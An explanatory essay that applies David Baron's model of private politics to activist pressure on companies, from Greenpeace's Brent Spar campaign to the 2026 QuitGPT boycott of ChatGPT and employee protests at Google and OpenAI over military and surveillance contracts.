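# David Baron's theory of private politics and activist campaigns against AI companies

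## What private politics is and how Baron's model predicts a company's response

Private politics is conflict in which activists try to change a company's conduct directly, without relying on lawmaking or the courts. David P. Baron, a political economist at Stanford, introduced the term in the early 2000s. He and Daniel Diermeier then built a formal model of what activists demand and when a company gives way. The best-known cases involve oil, soft drinks and fast food. AI companies have become targets more recently. Consumers boycotted ChatGPT in 2026, employees of AI companies have signed open letters, and protesters have staged blockades and hunger strikes.

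### Private and public politics

*Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) uses "private" to mean that the parties do not rely on public order, through either lawmaking or the courts. "Politics" means individual or collective attempts by people to further their interests "by imposing their will on others". Public politics is the pursuit of change through legislatures, regulators or courts.

Activists can often choose between public and private politics. In 2000 Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola, a sponsor of the Sydney Olympics, to stop cooling its dispensing machines with hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases. Baron (2003) points out in *Going Head to Head* that Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban, or asked environmental agencies for new rules. Instead it launched a boycott and invited the public to paste posters of Coke's polar bears on a melting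 ice cap onto the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would drop the gases by the 2004 Athens Olympics.

*Private Politics* contains four models, which roughly follow a conflict from beginning to end. In one, the activist and the company compete for public support by supplying information. In another, consumers decide whether to join a boycott; the working-paper version (Baron 2001) specifies that they choose its size and timing. In a third, the two sides bargain over a settlement of the boycott. In the last, they choose a private ordering, an arrangement without legal force that governs their conflict after the settlement. Because their interests still differ and no court will enforce the ordering, it lasts only while both sides find it worth keeping.

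### A campaign that worked and one that failed

The Brent Spar was a floating oil storage buoy of about 14,500 tons that Shell UK no longer needed and planned to sink in the Atlantic. Greenpeace's *Brent Spar* (2016) puts the cost of sinking it at £19 million and of dismantling it on land at £41 million. Shell had already won in public politics. Ragnar Lofstedt, then a lecturer in environmental strategy at the University of Surrey, recounts that the British government notified other European countries of the plan, heard no objection within the 60 days allowed, and issued the licence.

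On 30 April 1995 fourteen Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, along with nine journalists who sent out pictures by satellite. The occupation lasted three weeks. A boycott of Shell's petrol stations followed, strongest in Germany, where drivers could fill up elsewhere at almost no extra cost. Baron reports that German sales fell by 20 to 30 per cent in June, and by as much as 40 per cent in some areas. Lofstedt gives 10 to 20 per cent across 1,700 stations over ten days, while Greenpeace claims about half. Shell cancelled the sinking on 20 June, hours before it was due to take place.

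Shell faced other pressures besides lost sales. Chancellor Helmut Kohl protested to the British prime minister, John Major, and worker representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board objected in public. People also damaged fifty German petrol stations, two of them with fire-bombs, according to the historian Hacke (2023), and Greenpeace had to remind its supporters that it did not condone violence. No one can say how much of Shell's retreat each of these pressures explains, but the law did not require it. The British government, which had licensed the sinking, supported it to the end, and Major called Shell "wimps" for abandoning it.

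Doubts about Greenpeace's facts came afterwards. On 16 June the group had claimed that the buoy held more than 5,000 tons of oil, against Shell's figure of 100 tons of sludge. Schoon (1995), in *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology*, describes the mistake. Activists had lowered sample containers down vent pipes, and the containers may have picked up oil trapped in the pipes. Greenpeace apologised in September. Mösch (2005), in *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On*, places the admission before Shell's retreat, but Schoon's report from the time rules that out. An article in *Nature* judged that sinking the buoy would probably have had minimal environmental effect. Two marine scientists at a government-funded laboratory also criticised Shell's evidence, writing that a report the company had commissioned understated the number of species on the deep sea floor and ignored undersea storms.

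The false figure appeared only four days before Shell gave in, when the boycott was already under way, so it probably explains little of the fall in sales. Greenpeace's main argument had always been the moral one that a rich company should not dump its rubbish in the sea when ordinary people sort theirs. In *The Brent Spar Controversy*, Löfstedt and Renn (1997) think the sinking would probably have passed unnoticed if the media and Greenpeace had not amplified it and if Shell and the British government had seemed more trustworthy.

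The civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had tried something similar in 1982 against the brewer Anheuser-Busch. He reasoned that because black Americans bought 15 per cent of the company's beer, it should keep 15 per cent of its bank deposits in black-owned banks and make 15 per cent of its purchases from black businesses, which should also make up 15 per cent of its wholesalers. If the company refused, his organisation, Operation PUSH, would start a nationwide boycott under the slogan "Bud is a dud".

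The campaign failed, even though beer drinkers can change brands as easily as drivers can. Baron gives several reasons. Minorities already made up 18 per cent of the company's workforce, and it kept $10 million in minority-owned banks. Jackson had annoyed the black community in St. Louis, the company's home city, by charging $500 for entry to a conference, and had then threatened a local black newspaper with a $3 million libel suit. The chairman, August Busch III, refused to meet him, which deprived him of a media event. Meanwhile a black board member, Wayman Smith, held his own press conferences in the cities where Jackson was appearing. When Busch agreed to meet him in September 1983, Jackson came away without a reciprocity agreement and blamed his earlier criticism on "a failure of communication".

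Baron's advice to activists fits the two cases. A good issue is simple to state, matters morally to a wide public and attracts the media. A good target sells consumer goods with a low switching cost, meaning that customers lose little by moving to a competitor. A company is also a better target if it does visible harm such as pollution, has a combative style, or operates in many countries, so that activists in one country can punish what it does in another. Anheuser-Busch's products had low switching costs, but the company still beat the campaign, because a boycott also needs people who want to take part.

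### The model, step by step

Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, define a campaign as a demand, a promised reward if the target accepts and a threatened harm if it refuses. Write x for the company's practices, measured so that a higher x is better in the activist's eyes. Current practice is x_0 and the demand is x_D. The company's profit, π(x), falls as x rises. The reward is r, the harm is h, and the activist makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The company concedes if

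π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

The left side is what the company earns if it meets the demand and collects the reward, such as an endorsement or good publicity. The right side is what it earns if it carries on as before and suffers the harm. So the company gives in when conceding costs it no more than the reward and the harm added together, whether or not the activist is right.

The activist does not know what kind of company it faces. With probability p the target is responsive and follows the rule above; otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses whatever the consequences. The activist therefore expects to give the reward with probability p and to carry out its threat with probability 1 − p.

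In the 2006 draft of the paper, Baron and Diermeier give an example with simple functions. Each unit of x is worth γ to the activist and costs the company η in profit. Providing a reward r costs the activist αr², and inflicting a harm h costs it βh². Because of the squares, each additional unit of reward or harm costs the activist more than the last. For example, the tenth thousand boycotters are harder to recruit than the first thousand.

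The activist asks for as much as a responsive company will just accept, so the condition holds with equality. That gives η(x_D − x_0) = r + h, or

x_D = x_0 + (r + h)/η

The activist's expected gain, compared with doing nothing, is then

p[γ(r + h)/η − αr²] − (1 − p)βh²

An extra unit of reward buys γ/η of improvement and costs 2αr. Both happen only if the target accepts, so p cancels out. An extra unit of harm also buys γ/η, with probability p, but it costs 2βh with probability 1 − p. Setting benefit equal to cost in each case gives the best campaign:

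r* = γ/(2ηα)

h* = pγ/(2ηβ(1 − p))

x_D* = x_0 + (r* + h*)/η

A higher cost of conceding, η, reduces the reward worth offering and the harm worth threatening, and it also reduces the improvement that each unit of pressure produces. The amount by which the demand exceeds current practice therefore falls with the square of η. The table shows this for γ = 4 and α = β = 1.

| Case | Reward | Harm | Demand above x_0 | Activist's expected gain |
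|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, p = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| η = 4, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| η = 1, p = 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 |

If the activist in the middle row still demanded 4, the reward and harm would have to total 16. With an even split between them, the activist's expected cost would be 64 and the expected value of the improvement would be 8, so a sensible activist would ask for less or pick another target.

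The Brent Spar dispute can be read this way, although Baron's account of it predates the model and applying the model to it is an inference. By Greenpeace's figures, not dumping this one buoy at sea cost Shell about £22 million. Greenpeace also estimated that Shell had about 400 more platforms to scrap and would save about £8 billion by dumping them all at sea. Shell's concession in June 1995 covered only the Brent Spar. The far costlier question of whether other platforms could be dumped moved to public politics, and in 1998 the governments that oversee the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic banned the dumping of steel installations.

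The bottom row of the table shows why campaigns rely more on threats than on rewards. An activist has to carry out the harm only if the target refuses, so it risks little by making a large threat against a company that will probably concede. Baron and Diermeier add that rewards alone raise profits and may attract more investment in the practice the activist opposes. If β falls, for instance because the internet makes boycotts easier to organise, both the harm and the demand increase.

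The model has only two players, so it leaves out regulators and the radical flank effect, which is the effect of a more confrontational group on what a moderate one can obtain. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) later took up the radical flank effect in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*.

### Improving before the campaign arrives

A company can also act first through self-regulation, a change of practice that it makes on its own, often to forestall a campaign or a law. In the top row of the table, a campaign leaves a responsive company 2 worse off whether it concedes or refuses. The company is therefore better off making any voluntary improvement that leaves it less than 2 worse off, provided the improvement keeps the activist away. The activist expects to gain 4 from campaigning and would gain the same from one unit of improvement without a campaign, so both sides prefer an improvement of between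 one and two units to a campaign.

The arrangement works only if the activist can commit to stopping. Otherwise it can accept the improvement, treat the new practice as x_0 and ask for four more units. This is the hold-up problem, and a company that expects it does not improve in the first place. Baron and Diermeier suggest that reputation can help, since an activist that runs many campaigns has reason to keep its promises.

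Self-regulation can benefit a company even without a promise if it leads the activist to target another company. Companies then compete not to be the worst in their industry, which can lead to a race to the top. In 1997 the oil company BP accepted that climate change called for action and promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 per cent. When Greenpeace and others launched a boycott of Exxon Mobil's Esso stations in 2001, their website contrasted Esso with companies like BP. But BP's green image also gave activists a new standard to hold it to. One Greenpeace campaigner, whom Baron quotes, said the branding had given the group "the impetus to push them to fulfill the implicit promises they've made". The dispute at the time was over oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge, and in November 2002 BP left the group lobbying to allow the drilling.

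*Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) drops the idea of a binding promise. Instead, better practices lower the chance that a campaign would succeed, so a company can improve its practices until a campaign is no longer worth launching. Deterring a campaign this way costs the most for soft companies, which are the most vulnerable to pressure, and some of them prefer to risk a campaign. Other companies are too hard to threaten and maximise their profits, though activists may still reach them through their suppliers and distributors.

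Baron argues that the threat of campaigns may matter more than the campaigns themselves. He compares it to the US president's veto. Congress rewrites bills in advance to avoid a veto, so the number of vetoes understates the president's power. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a company that changes its practices before a campaign begins seldom explains why.

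### Looking tough and fighting back

If activists prefer soft targets, a soft company gains by appearing hard. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the company sends a signal about its type before the campaign begins, and a company that reveals itself as soft faces bigger demands and threats. Soft companies therefore sometimes imitate hard ones, and activists only partly believe tough talk.

A company can also fight once a campaign has started. If it fights with intensity f and public support for the campaign is θ, the campaign succeeds with probability

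q = θh/(θh + f)

When θh and f are both 2, the campaign has an even chance of succeeding. Doubling public support raises that to two in three. Whether the company fights depends on what it expects to happen if it loses. If the activist will use a victory to make the most aggressive demand it can, the company fights. If the activist can commit to not doing so, a responsive company concedes at once and only a recalcitrant one resists. Anheuser-Busch's counter-campaign fits the formula, though this is again an inference, because Smith's press conferences raised f and Jackson's quarrels in St. Louis had already lowered θ.

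### Five predictions

A company's refusal is by itself weak evidence for or against the model, because an observer can always decide afterwards that the company was recalcitrant. A fair test needs estimates, made independently of the company's response, of what the demand would have cost the company and how much the activists could have harmed it. With that caution, the theory yields five predictions for the campaigns against AI companies.

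1. Companies meet cheap, specific demands and refuse costly ones. The part about cost comes from the model. The part about specificity is an inference from Baron's advice to choose issues that people can grasp at once.
2. Consumer brands with low switching costs are vulnerable, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses are less so.
3. Responsive targets face larger demands, and so do companies whose practices are already better. In the linear example, better practice raises the level that activists demand but not the size of the step they ask for.
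4. Companies self-regulate when doing so ends the campaign or diverts it to a competitor. Where activists cannot credibly promise to stop, the hold-up problem should discourage voluntary improvements.
5. Companies cultivate a reputation for toughness, and they fight when they expect a concession to bring further demands.

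## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

ChatGPT has most of the features Baron looks for in a boycott target. It is a consumer brand with close competitors, and users can switch to one in minutes. The boycott of early 2026 is therefore a test of his model under conditions that should favour activists. The journalists and campaigners who described the boycott did not mention Baron, so the comparison with his model is an inference.

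### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow their use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He conceded that the government may legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, but objected that AI can assemble such records into a picture of anyone's whole life and that the law has not caught up. He also argued that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack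 targets without a human.

The department had threatened to drop Anthropic and label it a "supply chain risk". It had also threatened to force the company to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out its technology within six months. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply-chain label, which normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had publicly supported Anthropic's position earlier that week, announced that OpenAI would supply the classified networks instead.

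Quiroz-Gutierrez values the deal at up to $200 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) gives the same figure for a one-year contract that OpenAI won in June 2025, so the value of the classified work alone is uncertain.

### The boycott and its numbers

The QuitGPT campaign began before the contract. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. At that stage the organisers counted about 17,000 pledges to cancel.

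The Pentagon deal brought far more people into the boycott. On 2 March Farrant (2026) reported QuitGPT's claim that 1.5 million people had taken action, and within days Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported 2.5 million. Both totals combine people who cancelled a subscription with people who made a pledge on the website or only shared a post. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if all 2.5 million had left, it would have lost less than 0.3 per cent of its users.

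Better evidence comes from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026) published its estimates in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The table gives the change from the previous day in the United States; a dash means that Lee gives no figure.

| Measure | Average over previous 30 days | Fri 27 Feb | Sat 28 Feb | Sun 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | +9% | – | +295% | – |
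| ChatGPT downloads | +2% | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT one-star reviews | – | – | +775% | +100% |
| Claude downloads | – | +37% | +51% | – |

A rise of 295 per cent means about four times as many people removed the app on Saturday as on Friday. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls ran at three times their level of the previous month. Both increases are well outside the normal daily variation. But Lee gives no absolute number of uninstalls, and the effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13 per cent on the Saturday, but the total was only 2 per cent below the previous week's, so part of the fall may be an ordinary weekend dip. Worldwide use rose 3 per cent on the Monday.

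Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store on 28 February. It had been climbing for weeks, from 42nd place before Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI for putting advertising into ChatGPT. According to Sensor Tower, Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads on 2 March. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that a competing firm, Appfigures, puts the date at 28 February. It also reports a third firm, Similarweb, warning that the Pentagon dispute may not be the only cause of Claude's growth.

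### What OpenAI changed

Altman spent Saturday evening on the social network X answering questions about the deal. On Monday 2 March he announced new terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the relevant parts of both the original and the new terms.

The original contract allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, with the limits set by existing law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that private information did not include the location, browsing and financial data that the government buys from brokers. The new text bars the department from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home and explicitly covers personal data acquired commercially. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would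 not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, quotes Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, as saying in the Saturday session, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". Two days later, the contract language addressed such purchases. The change was therefore substantive, although the word "intentionally" still leaves room for surveillance that the department could describe as incidental. The two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it on 3 March.

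The amendment did not change the contract's terms on weapons. The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. Charles Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, objected that the department can change its own policies at any time. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to those policies as they stood when it was signed. The company also says that it supplies its models only through the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

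QuitGPT wanted much more. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information safely, the organisers say the boycott will end only when OpenAI has met their demands and someone has verified it. OpenAI's executives must stop all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company must refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers cite the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's advice that "the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow, and they are easy". Deleting an app is easy, but QuitGPT's demands are not narrow, because they cover both the company's military work and its executives' private donations.

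In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company either accepts a demand or refuses it. OpenAI refused the demands on QuitGPT's list, since it kept the contract and only tightened one of its limits. That amendment looks more like self-regulation than acceptance. But some critics had asked only about purchased data, and they got most of what they wanted. If the amendment counts as meeting their demand, the episode supports the first prediction, that companies meet specific demands that require little of them and refuse those that require a lot.

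The Pentagon agreed to the new language within days, and one of its officials told Axios that it proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Yet Kahn, citing *The Atlantic*, reports that analysis of purchased data had been one of the main obstacles in the talks with Anthropic. The department thus gave OpenAI something close to what it had denied Anthropic a week earlier. The backlash may have made the new language easier for OpenAI to get, since the department was by then assuring Americans that it did not intend to spy on them, and it had just dropped one supplier.

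### How much the boycott explains

The boycott was one of several pressures on OpenAI that weekend. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, and one of them, Leo Gao, publicly called the contract's safeguards "window dressing". Altman's best-known admission, that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", first appeared in a message to staff. The Decoder attributes the amendment to both employees' questions and customers' cancellations.

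The content of the change suggests that the employees and the lawyers influenced it more than the boycott did. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance that AI could make possible, according to TechRadar. The new clause about data brokers answers this specialist's complaint, and users could not have requested such a specific clause by deleting an app. The boycott probably had more effect on how quickly OpenAI made the change, because it turned a technical argument into a public embarrassment over one weekend. No one outside OpenAI can separate the boycott's effect from that of the employees and lawyers with any confidence.

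The organisers' own figures help to explain why the boycott did not end OpenAI's Pentagon contract. They estimate that they caused more than 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org did not verify. At $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT's standard paid plan, that comes to $48 million a year if nobody returns, while the contract was worth up to $200 million. The comparison is rough, because revenue is not profit and a damaged reputation can cost more than the subscriptions lost in the first month. Other claims in the interview are weaker. The organisers say that uninstalls rose by almost 600 per cent, about twice Sensor Tower's figure, and that the cancellations cut OpenAI's market capitalisation by $1.5 billion, although the company had no publicly traded shares.

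### After the first week

ChatGPT was back at the top of the App Store by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026). Its total downloads in March were 8 per cent higher than in February. But Apptopia (2026), another firm that tracks apps, estimates that ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot users fell to 38.7 per cent in March, while the number of daily Claude users rose by 167 per cent.

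The dispute probably accelerated a shift that was already under way, and not all of the change can be credited to the boycott. ChatGPT's share fell in March for the fourth month in a row, and it had been almost 52 per cent six months earlier. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, described the decline more than three weeks before the Pentagon deal. Apptopia estimated that Claude's share of daily American users had also risen, from about 1.5 per cent in January to nearly 4 per cent in February.

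Many of the people who tried Claude kept ChatGPT as well. Apptopia compared how much time people spent in their original chatbot app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second one. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT afterwards. In every other pairing it examined, people spent more time in their original app. Easy switching helps a boycott to start, but it also lets customers split their time between two products or drift back to the first.

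The campaign continued after Altman announced the amendment on 2 March. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters the next day. In June, when reports appeared that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, QuitGPT issued a new statement against the company. By then QuitGPT claimed four million participants on its website. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) traces that total to signatures, social media shares and app data. One supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures in support of cancelling the university's OpenAI contract, which the organisers value at more than a million dollars a year.

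By September the organisers had moved into public politics. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to pledge to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and that Brockman helped create. More than 50 organisations joined the coalition, and Senator Edward Markey was among those who took the pledge.

This sequence fits the hold-up problem. OpenAI improved its terms, and the activists kept pursuing their other demands. They broke no commitment, because they had never promised to stop in return for a better surveillance clause. But a company watching the episode would have little reason to expect that a partial improvement would end a campaign.

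### Evidence from other boycotts

Baron lists studies of share prices that disagree on whether boycotts hurt companies. Davidson, Worrell and El-Jelly (1995) looked at 40 boycotts announced between 1969 and 1991 and found that the targets' shares fell significantly. Koku, Akhigbe and Springer (1997) studied 54 targets and found a significant rise. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that the boycott of South Africa had no significant effect on American firms. The effect may depend on what activists accuse a company of doing. After the protests at the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle, companies that activists accused of environmental damage had lower returns, while those they accused of abusing workers did not.

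These studies measure what investors expected a boycott to cost, not whether the company gave in. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that succeed. A tally of boycotts would also leave out any AI company that saw the weekend backlash against OpenAI and tightened its military terms before facing a boycott itself.

An earlier protest by ChatGPT users had a clearer result. On 6–7 August 2025 OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Within days Altman acknowledged users' complaints and brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work.

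The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters wrote but not how many customers were ready to leave. Still, the model predicts the contrast with QuitGPT. The #Keep4o users wanted one thing, OpenAI already had it, and restoring it upset no other customer. Their attachment to GPT-4o would normally have made ChatGPT hard to leave, but OpenAI removed that reason to stay when it withdrew GPT-4o.

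### A rival and a government customer

Baron and Diermeier's two-player model does not include a competitor that gains from a boycott. Angry ChatGPT users could move to Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing a chatbot's stored memories, which made moving easier. In the model's terms, a rival that is easy to switch to lowers β, the activists' cost of inflicting harm. Consumers who switched also rewarded Anthropic while punishing OpenAI. Claude's revenue from in-app purchases rose 28 per cent on 27 February and a further 25 per cent the next day. Anthropic had not bargained with activists for this reward, because it had adopted the policy they wanted before they asked.

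The Pentagon's part matters more, because it was a customer that could punish a company for adopting that policy. Let g stand for the cost of such punishment. A responsive company then concedes only if

π(x_D) + r − g ≥ π(x_0) − h

In the linear example, the penalty g lowers the largest demand the company will accept from x_0 + (r + h)/η to x_0 + (r + h − g)/η. With η = 1 and a reward and harm of 2 each, the activists can obtain 4 units of improvement when g is zero and only 1 unit when g is 3. This extension is not Baron and Diermeier's, but it accounts for OpenAI's partial concession. The Pentagon was willing to sign a tighter surveillance clause, so OpenAI could make that improvement without penalty. Rejecting "all lawful purposes" would have brought a large penalty, which OpenAI had just seen Anthropic incur.

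The courts later sided partly with Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the supply-chain designation as unlawful retaliation, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. A separate designation under another statute was still before an appeals court in Washington, which had declined to suspend the restrictions while it considered the case, according to MeriTalk. In early September a Pentagon official said publicly that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. Lin's ruling did not require the department to buy from Anthropic, and by June the department had already completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers. An AI company that copied Anthropic's policy therefore risked losing the Pentagon as a customer even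 if it won in court.

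## Open letters and protests by AI companies' own employees

Employees can pressure an AI company in ways that customers cannot. They can resign, refuse to work on a project, give information to journalists, or lend their expertise to outside critics. In March 2026, staff of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting a competitor, Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the same dispute.

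### Why researchers have bargaining power

Baron's main example of harm is lost sales, but h in the model can stand for any harm that a company suffers by refusing. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, does not cite Baron but draws a similar idea from labour economics, which treats bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side while bearing one's own. Belfield argues that AI researchers had a lot of bargaining power because companies wanted more of them than existed. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company was doing.

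If replacing one researcher costs a company $400,000 in recruitment and delay, about 1,700 subscribers paying $20 a month would have to leave for a year to cost it as much revenue. The scarcity of researchers also lowers β, the activists' cost of inflicting harm, since a researcher with other job offers gives up little by resigning. Other employees risk more. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 44 American tech workers and union staff involved in organising, notes that many foreign engineers hold visas tied to their employer and that companies increasingly retaliate against organisers.

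The number of signatures on a letter is a poor measure of the threat behind it. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, reasoned that Google would not care if 100 random research engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it could hardly replace. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes trying to organise a campaign on that basis.

### Project Maven

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees signed an open letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. Belfield counts 3,000 signatures in April, and *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of more than 4,000. Several employees resigned.

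In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In October it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion. Google said that the work might conflict with its principles and that the company lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so the employees' protests only partly explain the withdrawal.

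The concession was incomplete. Google kept the Maven contract until it expired, and the principles still allowed it to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The concession was also fairly cheap. The head of Google's cloud business told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, although internal emails show that executives hoped the contract would grow much larger.

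Even so, employee pressure explains more here than in the ChatGPT boycott. Google faced no consumer boycott over Maven and no legal obstacle to renewing the contract, and within three months it had partly met both of the letter's demands. Belfield suggests that Google's managers and the Pentagon had thought they were the only two parties to the decision and were unprepared for a third.

### How long the weapons pledge lasted

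Google's AI Principles had no legal force, so they resemble what Baron calls a private ordering, although that comparison is an inference. Google removed the principles' prohibitions on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after publishing them. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

By then Google's employees had less power to punish such a change. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), current and former staff said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position. A former employee who had resigned over Maven added that Google had closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists employees had used to organise. Military work had probably also become more attractive to Google as AI models grew more useful to armed forces.

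In the hold-up problem, activists reopen a settlement, but at Google the company reopened it once its employees were less able to resist. Baron's theory predicts that a side will do this when a private ordering no longer suits it, but Google's decision is also consistent with a sincere change of mind. Hassabis argues that AI companies need to work with democratic governments. He maintains that Google's principles have not changed, because the company still considers whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms.

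Turner objects that a principle is something a company commits to in advance. This also matters for enforcement, because employees can tell when their company breaks a ban on weapons work but can rarely show that it has weighed benefits and harms badly, especially when the work is classified.

### Project Nimbus

Employees have had much less success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. Hundreds of workers have signed letters or joined demonstrations asking the companies to withdraw, because they believe the technology helps the military occupation of Palestinian territory. The companies say the contract is not for military work. In April 2024, protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 employees within days, and the organisers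 later put the total at about 50.

According to Pi and colleagues, the contract prevents the two companies from stopping service because of boycott pressure and from denying it to particular government bodies. They contrast this with Maven, where Google could let the contract expire, and conclude that the clause made the employees' protests ineffective.

Their argument fits easily into Baron's model, though it does not rely on it. Suppose that withdrawing would cost Google 4 in lost profit, and that the reward and the threatened harm add up to 5. A responsive Google would concede. If breaking the contract brings a further penalty of 10, the reward and harm must total at least 14 for it to concede. If employees cannot raise the total that high, the company will behave as if it were recalcitrant, whatever its managers think of the demand.

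The clause should also discourage activists from starting a campaign. In the earlier numerical example, reducing the probability that the target is responsive from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the best threat from 2 to about 0.2 and the activists' expected gain from 4 to about 0.4. Employees have nevertheless protested for years. Some may be acting from conscience, and others may hope to influence the next contract, which the clause does not cover. A company can also still withdraw by breaking the contract and accepting the consequences. But the dismissals made protesting riskier for everyone who kept their job.

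### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six remained anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks of AI are not yet subject to any law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

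1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that an employee has already earned.
2. It will give employees an anonymous way to report risks to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

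OpenAI had already acted on the first of these. In May the news site Vox revealed that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, had refused to sign that agreement. Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise. This change came before the letter, so the letter did not cause it, though Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage could have.

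The changes after the letter were smaller. Anthropic said in July that it would stop putting such clauses in its severance agreements, and OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October. The fourth principle would have constrained companies the most, because it would have limited their control over confidential information. Some of the signatories' aims later moved into public politics, and a California law from September 2025 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

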